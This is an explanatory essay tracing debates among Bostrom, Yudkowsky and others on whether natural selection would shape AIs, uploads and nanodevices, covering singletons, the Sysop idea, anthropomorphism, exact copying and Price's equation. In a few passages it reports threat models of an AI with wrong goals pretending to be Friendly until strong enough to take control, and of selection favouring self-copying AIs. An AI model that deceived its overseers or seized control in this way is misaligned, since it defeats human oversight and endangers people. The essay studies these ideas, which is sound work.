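Bostrom also considered the hopeful reply that play and art might survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. He gave three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would get better evidence of its abilities while using fewer resources. And the displays that survived might be worthless in themselves.

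### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom called agents that keep consciousness and these unproductive interests *eudaemonic*, from the Greek for flourishing. They could die out as competitors took their resources, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. He doubted they could protect their property forever, but thought that even if they survived, their shrinking share would be a disaster because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

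These outcomes are very different for anyone who cares mainly about the people who already exist. If a billion happy people keep everything they own while unconscious machines fill the next galaxy, that is a disaster only if we count the happy lives that could have existed there. Bostrom also accepted that unconscious robots could benefit eudaemonic agents, even while reducing the agents' share of wealth, if the robots made total wealth grow enough. A falling share is therefore a bad sign only if the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have had more wealth in absolute terms.

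### Why taxes would need a singleton

Bostrom thought that preventing every dangerous variant from arising was unworkable, so he proposed changing which variants do well. Laws and institutions already shape people's *fitness function*, the biological term for the relation between an organism's traits and its reproductive success. A ban on outsourcing would be crude, because outsourcing would be the best way to do many jobs. He preferred to subsidise eudaemonic minds and tax outsourcing enough for those minds to thrive.

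He gave three reasons for not leaving this to the market. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob eudaemonic ones, by force or by influencing legislation. Eudaemonic agents or their offspring might change their values. Their survival into the far future is also a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so even those who want it will tend to leave the cost to others.

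Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one country outsourcers can increase their numbers by 12 percent a year and eudaemonic agents by 10 percent. A tax on outsourcers and a subsidy for eudaemonic agents bring both groups to 11 percent, and the mix stops changing. But a rival country of outsourcers with no such tax grows at 12 percent. If the two countries start out equal, the rival is about two and a half times as large after one century and nearly ninety times as large after five. Selection now acts on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom added that the first country might foresee this and drop its policy before any rival overran it.

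He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to punish it for being inefficient. The argument works if the larger power can eventually overrun or absorb the smaller one. If defence is much easier than attack, a small eudaemonic country could survive indefinitely and be outcompeted only in the second sense, through peaceful competition. In a 2002 post, Wei Dai listed peaceful competition as one of four possible outcomes of the singularity, alongside a singleton, a family of friendly superintelligences and violent competition. He had seen no convincing argument that any one was more likely than the others.

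The conclusion is also partly true by definition. Bostrom defined a singleton so broadly that almost any arrangement that reliably restrained every competitor would qualify, including a stable alliance of leading powers. This makes his claim hard to deny, but it gives no reason to prefer a ruling AI to a treaty. Bostrom described how an alliance might emerge from a general war. If advanced minds could prove that they had committed themselves permanently to one side, eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe afterwards. He preferred to create a singleton directly and avoid the war.

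A singleton that spread through space would face the same problem among its own colonies. Bostrom suggested giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that all offspring must share that desire. This relies on the kind of faithful inheritance he had doubted in general, though a singleton would have to preserve only one desire and could delay colonisation until it knew how.

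### Benefits, dangers and likelihood

In his 2006 note *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom treated evolution as one of several problems that a world of independent powers might be unable to solve. A singleton could also prevent arms races and the race to colonise space. If the world formed a fair singleton early, no state or small group could use a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. The note's definition requires only that a singleton be able to solve such problems, whereas the 1998 post had seemed to require efficiency. A singleton could therefore be "good, bad, or neutral".

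The main danger of a singleton is that a whole civilisation could go bad at once. Bostrom pointed out that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, better-run states may overtake it or invade. Its people may leave, ideas may arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to richer neighbours. None of this could rescue a world under a bad singleton. Several of these protections are forms of competition, so a singleton that ended harmful selection could also end the kind that weeds out bad governments. Bostrom therefore suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it. He also warned of the harm from extra bureaucracy and from any attempt to unite the world by force.

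The *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thought this "more likely true than not". He extended a historical trend in which people had moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and then to international organisations. Surveillance and AI might make central control easier, though cryptography might make it harder. A singleton might form if one group got far enough ahead in AI or nanotechnology to stop everyone else from catching up, or if public support for one grew, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the two world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend is weak evidence, because every earlier merger left other powers outside, and fear of those powers was often a reason to unite.

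### Yudkowsky's Sysop

While Bostrom's draft was circulating, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a similar arrangement with an AI in charge. A "Friendly" AI is one that reliably benefits humans and doesn't harm them. Yudkowsky hoped that the first superhuman AI would be Friendly and would serve as a "Transition Guide". He expected it to become a Sysop (short for "system operator"), a single operating system for the solar system and later for all of human space. The Sysop would let people do as they liked with their own matter but would stop them from, for instance, turning it into a laser aimed at someone's house, just as a computer's operating system blocks some instructions from the programs it runs.

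Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by criticising the future in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people live as software in many independent cities called polises. If attack is easier than defence, he wrote, building one independent AI after another is like turning over a deck of cards, and sooner or later one will be an aggressor that swallows everyone without strong defences. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each AI had a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be about 63 percent among 100 AIs and over 99 percent among 500. If defence is easier, some ruler can torture trillions of people inside a "hell polis" that nobody outside can break into.

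Neither problem requires natural selection. One aggressor can ruin the system without reproducing, and a hell polis would be terrible even if it never spread. Bostrom feared a gradual change across a whole population, while Yudkowsky feared rare disasters, so someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky addressed the worry that humanity might clone itself into poverty "three subjective seconds after the Singularity". He proposed dividing the solar system's matter among the six billion people then alive and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough matter and computing power to live on. If the Sysop enforced this rule, it would prevent Hanson's collapse to subsistence. Families that liked dividing their property could still end up with more members on average, but they wouldn't gain a larger share of the matter. Yudkowsky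 offered the scheme only to show that the problem could be solved.

### Expecting the remedy

Recommending a singleton as a remedy for selection requires different evidence from predicting one. The case for the remedy must show that selection would otherwise do harm, that this particular singleton would change the fitness function in the right direction, and that people could build it in time. A prediction only has to show that one power will probably win. But a power that wins a war or a technological race may have no interest in protecting eudaemonic people, and might tax them and subsidise the drudges. A singleton could therefore be likely and still not solve the problem Bostrom described.

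Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as conditional. He wrote that programmers shouldn't build it in as a goal, and that if someone showed that the two dangers didn't exist, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, his reason for expecting one would disappear. But he gave the same two dangers as reasons why the Transition Guide would *probably* create a Sysop. That prediction is reasonable if the AI is Friendly, powerful enough to act and right about the dangers, because a good agent with enough power tends to do what is best. Anyone who takes those conditions for granted will expect a Sysop, and there then seems to be little left to study about competition among many minds.

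In a September 2000 exchange on the Extropians list, Eugene Leitl, a persistent critic of the Sysop, asked what would stop self-copying programs from arising inside it or invading from outside. Yudkowsky replied that "Solar Defense is the Sysop's problem" and no more urgent there than in any other future. This is a fair answer about invaders, but copies arising inside a singleton could bring selection back, and leaving that to the Sysop assumes that it can control them. Leitl was still unsatisfied in 2002, telling the list that the designers of a safe AI would "have to slay Darwin, too", and that keeping Darwin out afterwards would be even harder.

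Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, asked the list in August 2001, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, answered that a society might never stabilize and might instead keep growing, suffering disasters and developing countermeasures. He also doubted that any overseer could keep up, since it would have to process about as much information as the society it watched. Sandberg thought it dangerous to call the Sysop the only realistic alternative to death, because this "forecloses further analysis" of the assumptions and the other options. His alternative was vague, as he partly admitted, and he didn't show that people would survive the disasters, but he was right that Atkins's question left out most of the possibilities.

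People in these circles still connected the singleton with selection in 2004. When Bostrom announced on the SL4 list that autumn that his paper was finished, list member Michael Wilson discussed uploads who might strip out their own consciousness to become more efficient, and warned that this could end in a universe full of "selfish replicators". He took this as a reason for wanting "Bostrom's singleton (Sysop)", treating the two proposals as the same, although Bostrom's category was much broader. But he wrote that even if a Sysop stopped people from harming each other, conscious minds would still have to compete with unconscious ones unless something kept the two apart.

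## Why did Yudkowsky reject evolutionary reasoning about AI?

The selfish replicators Wilson feared would have started out as human minds. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI written from scratch would have no reason to be selfish. In the chapter "Beyond Anthropomorphism", he traced selfishness, revenge and the urge to rebel to the particular history of human evolution. He called *anthropomorphism*, the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human, "the curse of futurists".

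Yudkowsky's argument bears on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a mind evolution didn't produce will lack the drives evolution gave us. The second is that AIs won't come under selection once they are built. The second doesn't follow from the first, because even if an AI began with no wish to multiply, competition could still favour whichever later versions multiplied most.

### Punching an AI in the nose

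A person who gets punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist. Yudkowsky imagined that a young AI might notice only that something had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. In another example, an AI that controls a city's traffic needs 512 gigabytes of memory, and someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can work out that it will now be worse at modelling traffic, but it has no built-in reason to think the attacker was aiming at "the AI" rather than at its memory chips or the city's roads.

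Yudkowsky argued that an instinct for retaliation is complicated machinery that doesn't appear in a program by accident. Humans have it because people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, so ancestors with the instinct left more descendants.

People repeatedly told Yudkowsky that an AI would see that retaliation was useful and give itself an instinct for it. He replied that the AI could simply retaliate when that served its goals. He argued that humans need ready-made reactions because our neurons fire only about 200 times a second, whereas a computer running billions of steps a second has time to work out the reason again each time. An instinct might save the AI a millisecond, but it would also make the AI retaliate when doing so defeated its own goals. This reply assumes that the AI judges changes to itself by its present goals, which he defended elsewhere in the work.

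Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness, under the heading "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Selection has acted mainly on individuals, so human drives are built around an "I". He wrote that if you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn around to see what was behind it. Some people thought that any mind able to represent itself would come to value itself. Yudkowsky answered that such a mind should then value its goal system, the part that does the valuing, whereas humans value the whole person, which is also the unit that reproduces.

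If Yudkowsky was right, a selfless AI has no suppressed selfishness waiting to break out. Rebellion in the human sense would also be unlikely, because humans evolved to resent low status in tribes where status helped determine who got food and mates. An AI might still try to exterminate humanity, but it wouldn't declare that humans had had their time.

Yudkowsky's later post *Why Does Power Corrupt* gives a similar explanation of the love of power. Men who used power to take more wives and feed their own children better left more descendants. One reader objected that an altruist should want power too, since it would help him do good. Evolution may explain why people enjoy power for its own sake, but this tells us little about behaviour, because power is useful for almost any goal.

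Yudkowsky had accepted that even an AI whose only goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake would seek allies while others could help or hurt it. He warned that an AI that had merely been our ally might "pension us off" with 1 percent of the galaxy once it no longer needed us. He also expected an AI whose goals had gone wrong to pretend to be Friendly until it was strong enough to stop. So an AI without evolved drives could still deceive people and take control in pursuit of its goals.

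An AI can also pick up human habits by imitation. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. He treated this as a minor oddity. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the exception matters much more now than it seemed to in 2001.

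### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky (2006) made the argument more general in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book published in 2008. He announced the chapter under an earlier title, called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

Yudkowsky began by explaining why humans are so alike. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population. If the genes are independent, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so selection can hardly favour the complete trait. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species already has most of the parts. Because humans are so alike, they can predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in each other's place, and they do the same when trying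 to predict something that isn't human.

People told Yudkowsky that an AI would give itself an instinct to retaliate. They had reached a human conclusion by steps that look neutral, like the illustrator he imagined defending the old pulp magazine covers that showed a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrator says that the alien would discover how pleasant soft skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it, but an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

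He also cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a computer called Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they treated Uncomp as strongly humanlike, though less so than other participants treated God in the same stories. This is decent evidence that people picture a computer as humanlike even when they consciously believe it is nothing like a person, but it doesn't show which forecasts about AI are wrong.

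Yudkowsky then asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humans in one tiny circle and AI designs spread over nearly all the rest. Any two AIs, he wrote, might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia". As support, he noted that ATP synthase, a molecular machine, is essentially the same in bacteria, plants and animals. When he repeated the example in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a 2008 blog post, a reader named Phil Goetz replied that every English document contains the word "the", but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Goetz was right that a shared component shows little about how similar two things are overall, but he agreed that the space of possible minds is very large.

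In the same post, Yudkowsky warned against claiming that all minds, or no minds, do something. If we count only minds that a trillion bits can describe, any such claim has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. By this standard, "no AI will be selfish" and "every AI will be selfish" are equally reckless, and he claimed neither.

The size of the space of possible minds doesn't settle which minds people will build or which of those will spread. Selection arguments address those questions, and a larger space only gives selection more designs to act on. Moravec's Exes could switch to iron skeletons but still had to compete. Finney had suggested in 1998 that selection might let us predict what superhuman minds do without knowing what they think, which makes evolutionary reasoning, used this way, an alternative to putting ourselves in the AI's place.

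*When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, which Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias in August 2008, supports only the claim about origins. He argued that a river can't be angry, because anger needs complex machinery and water has no history of inheritance, variation and selection that could have produced it. His only remark about AI was that a rock lacks even the simple search procedure of a chess program. That example shows that a programmer can supply some of the machinery a river lacks. The post doesn't address what happens to minds once they exist and start competing.

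### From origins to competition

Yudkowsky slides most clearly from one claim to the other in a passage of *Creating Friendly AI* headed "Anthropomorphic Capitalism". He was answering people who thought a community of selfish AIs would outcompete a community of Friendly AIs with shared goals. Their prediction was about competition and could be true whatever the AIs' origins. He replied that "the analogy between human and AI just broke down", as though his opponents had mistaken AIs for people.

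Yudkowsky argued that markets work well for humans because humans are selfish and markets turn selfishness to good use. He thought Friendly AIs could trade, give more resources to the best thinkers, or act as if they were selfish whenever that produced better results. They could also cooperate in ways that selfish AIs never would. This is a good answer to the claim that selfishness makes a society more productive.

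But the most productive agents aren't always the ones that spread. A Friendly AI spends some of its resources on people and accepts limits on how it treats them. For example, Yudkowsky recommended a rule that it not attack humans even when doing so looks like a good idea. A rival without these burdens can put more into growth. Yudkowsky's allowance for "pseudoselfish" behaviour would let Friendly AIs reduce the gap by growing first and being generous later, but the people they care about would need food and protection in the meantime.

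Yudkowsky added that even someone who was certain that Friendly AIs were less efficient should "take the performance hit and be done with it". This is sensible advice for one builder, but if ten others ignore it, their AIs will have the advantage unless the Friendly one can stop them. He expected it could, because the first Friendly AI would become the Transition Guide and then build a Sysop. His protection against selfish competitors therefore depended mainly on the power of the first AI, and only slightly on the absence of evolved drives.

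A later section of *Creating Friendly AI* considers selection among AIs, using the example of programmers who breed AIs by how well they play chess. Yudkowsky thought these AIs would evolve an instinct for protecting pawns, rather than the instinct for self-preservation that people assume. Losing a game is the only thing that threatens them, so caring about their own memory or wanting offspring would not help them. The traits that evolve depend on what the breeder rewards, and an economy that rewarded AIs for acquiring more hardware would favour quite different ones.

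Yudkowsky also considered Friendly AIs that might buy their own computers and reproduce "as participants in the economy". For a dangerous mutation to spread among them, it would have to pass an inspection of the new AI's code, change its goals in a way that neither the AI nor its neighbours could detect, and help it reproduce. The community could also keep copies of the original AI to check for gradual drift. Nothing comparable opposed evolution in humans. He concluded that a community of Friendly AIs should have enough self-awareness to "smash evolution flat".

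This argument supports the claim about the future without relying on anthropomorphism. It denies the selection argument's premise that nobody will be both able and willing to stop the process. But it assumes that every member of the community starts out Friendly and can be inspected. If a careless company releases its own selfish AI, the community has no mutation to catch, because the selfish type already exists. It only has to grow faster, as Hanson's most willing uploads did. Yudkowsky also argued that superintelligences wouldn't evolve because they would copy themselves exactly.

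Yudkowsky considered selection unsafe. The same section ends under the heading "Evolution is Not Safe", and his main safeguard was "Don't use evolution." A laboratory can follow that rule more easily than an AI industry can, because customers choosing among products and firms copying whatever sells are already a form of selection.

### Hens and energy traders

Yudkowsky returned to the dangers of selection in November 2007, in the Overcoming Bias post *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*. Chicken breeders had picked the hens that laid the most eggs, but some hens laid more because they bullied the others. Farmers had to clip the birds' beaks or cage them separately to stop them from pecking each other to death. When researchers bred from the best groups of hens instead, average survival rose from 160 to 348 days in six generations, and the mass of eggs per bird rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms.

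His other example was Enron, the energy company, which fired the bottom 10 percent of its staff each year and gave the top performers huge rewards. According to a blogger he quoted, the company ended up with aggressive, dishonest traders and lower real productivity. One reader objected that this was just a bad incentive scheme, which could be explained without evolutionary theory. The objection is partly right, since traders could learn to cheat without anyone being replaced. But yearly firings also change who is on the trading floor, so the traders were subject to selection even though they were intelligent and could plan ahead.

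In the post, Yudkowsky warned people against using evolution as a tool. People who try this, he wrote, get "*an* evolution" whose strength and direction depend on how they set it up, rather than the process that made butterflies. Twenty generations of breeding can't match 3.85 billion years of evolution, which is a good reason to doubt that a few rounds of competition would give AIs anything as elaborate as human jealousy. An evolutionary biologist replied in the comments that evolution is often slow only because selection is weak, and that simple multicellular life can evolve quickly in the laboratory when selection strongly favours it. Yudkowsky also mentioned bacteria that had evolved resistance to antibiotics within decades. A shift toward AIs that are less careful or quicker to copy themselves would need much less new machinery than jealousy.

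### What the argument got right

Yudkowsky's approach is easiest to defend as a correction to the assumption that every intelligent machine must be selfish and resentful. If that were true, people could only restrain such machines, bargain with them, or treat them well and hope for gratitude. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument was that Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things, not that "we have nothing to worry about". An AI that had never learned that running over pedestrians is bad might do it to speed up traffic, without hating anyone. Giving that AI better goals might help, since it has no resentment to restrain.

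In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky compared building a safe AI to building a bridge. Engineers can't say whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons, but they can choose a design they understand well enough to know it will. Similarly, researchers don't have to predict what AIs in general will want before building a safe one. He thought they might instead pile up algorithms that worked, as natural selection had, and believe without good reason that the result would be friendly.

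Designers' choices would matter even in a world of competing AIs, because selection can only spread types that already exist, and a community that polices itself needs members who want to do so. But unlike an engineer who has built a sound bridge, someone building one AI among many has to worry that a cheaper, less sound rival will multiply and replace it, unless their AI can control what the others become.

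## Would exact copying stop machines from evolving?

Exact copying seemed to offer a way to end selection without controlling the competitors. If every copy of a machine is identical to the original, the population has no inherited differences for selection to act on, however fiercely the machines compete. Nanotechnologists developed the idea first, because they worried that tiny self-copying machines might mutate and spread out of control. Yudkowsky later used it, among other arguments, against people who thought evolution would go on forever.

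### Designs that break when they change

In a 1989 paper, Eric Drexler compared how well organisms and designed machines can evolve. In his summary, which Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces, he first states that anything that evolves must regularly tolerate, and occasionally benefit from, sizeable structural changes that nothing else in the structure changes to match. Tolerating these changes means still working well enough to compete after every one of them.

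Animals adapt fairly well to a change in one part of the body. If a mutation lengthens a wolf's leg bones, the muscles and blood vessels grow to fit. But if one piston in a car engine comes out a centimetre too wide, the engine won't run unless someone also widens the cylinder. Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* gives Drexler's names for the two kinds of design, "O-style" for organic and "M-style" for mechanical. An M-style machine usually needs several coordinated changes before it improves, and these are very unlikely to occur together by chance.

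The same comment objects that evolution happens in the instructions, not in the finished body. Evolution therefore depends on whether small changes to the instructions produce other working designs. Suppose the engine's blueprint gives one number for the width of every piston and cylinder. An error in that number changes all the parts together, so the engine may still run. The objection is a good one, and it means that anyone who wants to prevent evolution has to look at how the blueprint is written.

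### Encrypted blueprints

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, held a workshop on nanotechnology safety in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The resulting guidelines discouraged evolution in self-copying manufacturing systems and recommended error-free copying. They also recommended that any device carrying its own building instructions encrypt them, so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

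With an ordinary blueprint, one wrong digit might make a rod slightly longer, and the machine might work just as well or even better. A suitable encryption method makes every part of the decoded blueprint depend on every digit of the stored version. One wrong digit then turns the whole blueprint into nonsense that the machine can't build anything from, so copying errors never produce slightly different working machines for selection to act on.

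Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, described a simpler check. The machine calculates a number, called a checksum, from its blueprint and stops copying if the number is wrong. But an error in the part that does the checking could let a mutant through, whereas an error in a decoder would leave the machine unable to read its instructions. A "broadcast architecture" is safer still, because a central transmitter sends out the instructions and the machines carry none of their own to pass on. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, gave this design as an example of a built-in control.

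Freitas and Merkle admitted that these safeguards have a drawback. They expected that hardware able to evolve would gain new capabilities faster than "centrally-planned machinery", and they called this a temptation. A company that followed the rules might therefore lose to one that ignored them. The Foresight guidelines were voluntary, and they warned that a 99.99 percent effective ban on nanotechnology would leave the technology's development to the other 0.01 percent. Jacobstein also accepted that a determined group could deliberately build replicators that spread in the wild.

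Encryption prevents copying errors, but a designer can still write a new blueprint and encrypt that. To stop evolution everywhere, someone would have to make every designer comply, and Bostrom had proposed a singleton partly because he thought nothing less could enforce such rules.

### Yudkowsky and Leitl in 1998

Late in 1998, Leitl asked on the Extropians list whether Yudkowsky was claiming that evolution would end with the singularity, and whether he could back that up. Yudkowsky's signed reply relied on shared values rather than exact copying. He thought that values were objective and that sufficiently intelligent minds would all discover the same ones, so they would have nothing to compete over. They would also find the same best way to act, such as expanding in all directions at the speed of light, so none would reproduce faster than the rest.

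Leitl thought a uniform civilisation would be dangerously unstable. He wrote that part of one clone might "grow frisky" and spread through all the others like a brush fire. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of an attack produced by random errors grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so the defences can grow just as slowly.

An example shows why he expected a logarithm. If an attack requires 100 particular binary digits, a random string has one chance in about 10^30 of containing them. A system that makes 10^30 random tries will probably find an attack of that size, but with a thousand times as many tries it will probably find one only about ten digits longer.

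This argument works for attacks that have to appear in one jump. But if a half-formed attack already spreads a little, there are soon many copies of it, and each copy is another chance for an error to improve it. This is how selection accumulates small gains. The defences would have to catch the weak early versions, which may be easy, but Yudkowsky's estimate doesn't show that it is.

His estimate also excluded deliberate attacks, because he expected no conflicts between superintelligences. So his answer to Leitl depended on the claim that superintelligences' goals would converge. That claim fits badly with the huge variety of possible minds he described in 2006.

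### Metzger's case for continued evolution

The argument resumed on the SL4 list in January 2004, in a thread called "Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence". Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, had written that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". He thought selection would continue as long as resources were limited and competing actors could pass on their characteristics.

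Yudkowsky answered that this wasn't enough to produce "a noticeable amount of selection pressure". That also required frequent deaths to free up resources, substantial variation in inherited traits and in reproduction, a correlation between the two, and many generations. Metzger replied to each condition in turn on 4 January, and some of his replies are better than others.

He pointed out that many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan but still evolve. Evolution therefore doesn't require ageing, although microbes die in huge numbers from other causes. He also expected the better prepared to go on destroying the less prepared, which would free up resources as Yudkowsky required. While there is room to grow, as in Lewontin's example of bacteria with plenty of broth, a type that reproduces faster can increase its share of the population without any deaths.

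Metzger denied that differences in reproduction had to be substantial, because small advantages accumulate through a "compound interest effect". He was right about this too, since a 1 percent advantage per generation multiplies one type's numbers relative to another's about a thousandfold in 700 generations. But Yudkowsky doubted there would be that many generations. Metzger answered that Russian experimenters had transformed wild animals in roughly six to twelve generations of breeding. Breeders who select strictly can change a population that fast, but they do it mostly by drawing on variation the animals already carry, which doesn't produce a new organ.

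His weakest reply was that the correlation between traits and reproduction would matter less once minds designed their descendants instead of relying on blind mutation. But selection can't spread a trait that makes no difference to reproduction, even if a mind designed it.

Yudkowsky and Metzger also disagreed about whether selection runs out of variants. Yudkowsky wrote that it "uses up" variation, since the alternatives disappear when one variant takes over. Metzger answered that he saw billions of species. Both observations are correct, because mutation keeps supplying new variants. Exact copying would remove accidental variation in machines, but designers could still introduce as many deliberate changes as they like.

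Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that intelligence improves things vastly faster than evolution. Metzger agreed that intelligence would guide much of future design, but expected competition to act on the results. Both can be true, as the history of web browsers shows. *The Selfish Machine*, a later reply to Hendrycks, argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. But a company can direct the design of its own AI without directing the whole market.

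### Price's equation

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias in November 2007. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quoted Metzger's remark about gravitation and asked, "How much selection pressure?" To answer, he used Price's equation for the change in a trait's average between generations. In full, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The symbols mean:

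- **z** is the amount of the trait that a parent has, and **z̄** is the average over all the parents.
- **Δz̄** is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents.
- **w** is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and **w̄** is the average of that number.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of w and z, meaning the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
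- **Δz** is the average trait of one parent's offspring minus the parent's own.
- **E** means the average over all the parents.

The first term is the effect of selection. The second, the transmission term, is the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose two programs differ in how eager they are to be copied, on a scale from 0 to 10. One scores 0 and leaves one copy. The other scores 10 and leaves three. The average score is 5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the covariance is 15 − 10 = 5, and the first term is 5 / 2 = 2.5. If the copies are exact, the average score rises from 5 to 7.5. But if users retrain the eager program's copies until they score 6, the transmission term is −3 and the average falls to 4.5, even though the eager program still left three times as many copies as the other one.

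Yudkowsky's version has only the first term, which is enough if offspring inherit the trait faithfully. He mentioned that other cases need a correction.

He drew two lessons from the equation. The first is that selection depends on doing better than others. A "Frodo gene" that saves the whole species from extinction doesn't become more common, because those without it benefit just as much. The second is that a trait can predict reproduction almost perfectly and still hardly change on average. If the fastest type reproduces only a tiny fraction faster than the slowest, the covariance is tiny too.

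### Why complex adaptations take so long

Yudkowsky wrote that a gene with a 3 percent advantage could spread through a population in 768 generations. This matches a standard approximation, 2 ln(N) / s, where N is the population size, s is the advantage and ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, the formula gives 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768. The gene takes about half of that time to spread from a single copy to half the population, and the rest to replace the remaining alternatives. But a new gene with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of taking over, because its first few carriers may die by accident.

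A complex adaptation needs many genes that depend on one another. If a second gene helps only organisms that already have the first, selection favors it only weakly until the first is common. Each gain therefore has to last for hundreds of generations until the next one arrives. DNA can preserve gains that long because it is digital and copies with about one error per hundred million letters.

These figures are in generations, so the time they represent depends on how fast the replicator copies itself. For humans, 768 generations is about 19,000 years. A program that copied itself every hour would go through 768 generations in 32 days.

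Corporations fail a different requirement, which is faithful copying. They compete, sometimes produce spin-offs, and sometimes die. But much of a company's character comes from its top managers, and a spin-off can't take copies of them. If each spin-off kept half of what was distinctive about its parent, only a sixteenth would be left after four generations. Yudkowsky concluded that whatever selection had favoured earlier would have been lost. He added that even with perfect copying, corporations would have had at most ten generations so far.

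He accepted that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but compared this to how stars that explode early are missing from the night sky. New stars don't inherit whatever made the surviving ones last, so stars don't evolve a mechanism for burning longer.

He also compared the contributions of selection and design in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If nine companies in ten fail, selection supplies a little over three bits. A complicated feature such as a production system might take hundreds of bits to specify, and people supply nearly all of them by thinking. This convincingly explains where the production system came from. But three bits are enough for selection to pick one strategy out of eight, including cutting corners on safety if that is already among them.

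### Nanodevices, prions and the resource limit

Artificial nanodevices should be able to copy their instructions digitally for thousands of generations, so they don't have the corporations' problem. Yudkowsky thought the Foresight Institute's encryption would still stop them from evolving, by removing the variation. If an assembly line makes a mistake, the faulty device still carries the correct blueprint, which its offspring will follow.

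The exception is an error that copies itself without changing the blueprint. Suppose a robot arm fails to pick up one carbon atom while building another arm, and the missing atom makes the new arm fail in the same way. Yudkowsky called such errors "prions", after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Freitas and Merkle had already quoted him on the idea in 2004, alongside a similar warning from the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix.

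He argued that a prion would make too little difference to matter. He imagined a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a prion that happens to save one atom, which cuts the copying time to 999.99999 seconds, a saving of one part in a hundred million. The prion's descendants would need a hundred million doublings, or about 3,200 years, to get one doubling ahead.

The devices would run out of material long before that. Yudkowsky gave no number for this limit, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose a device weighs 10^-15 kilograms, about as much as a bacterium. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, or 6 × 10^39 times as much, so the devices would match its weight after about 132 doublings (2^132 is about 5 × 10^39). At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take about a day and a half. By then, the prion's descendants would be ahead by less than one part in a million. Another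 18 or so doublings would use up the solar system.

After that, no device could reproduce until another one broke down and freed its atoms. Yudkowsky counted generations by the fraction of the population replaced, so replacing half the devices counts as half a generation. Diamond lasts so long that less than one generation might pass before the Sun died. He found this the most frightening thing about self-copying nanotechnology, because it could consume the Earth and then "nothing interesting would happen afterward".

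The calculation is correct for the prion he chose, but he gave little reason to think that every such error would have so small an effect. The resource limit, too, holds only if the devices don't consume each other. If one kind could take another apart for its atoms, many deaths and births would still follow after the Earth was gone, as Metzger had expected.

In any case, engineers no longer planned to build free-roaming devices of this kind. Drexler (2008) wrote in *No gooey nonsense* that the ideas in his 1986 book that inspired the runaway-machine stories were "thoroughly obsolete a few years later".

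The resource limit is weakest for software. Copying a program doesn't require new atoms, because the owner of a computer can delete one program and run another in seconds. Even if the number of computers stayed fixed, their owners could replace every program each week, which would allow 768 generations in under fifteen years.

### What the conditions imply

Yudkowsky ended *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* with a list of conditions:

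1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. The characteristics and reproduction stay correlated.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations.
6. New individuals often make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many iterations.

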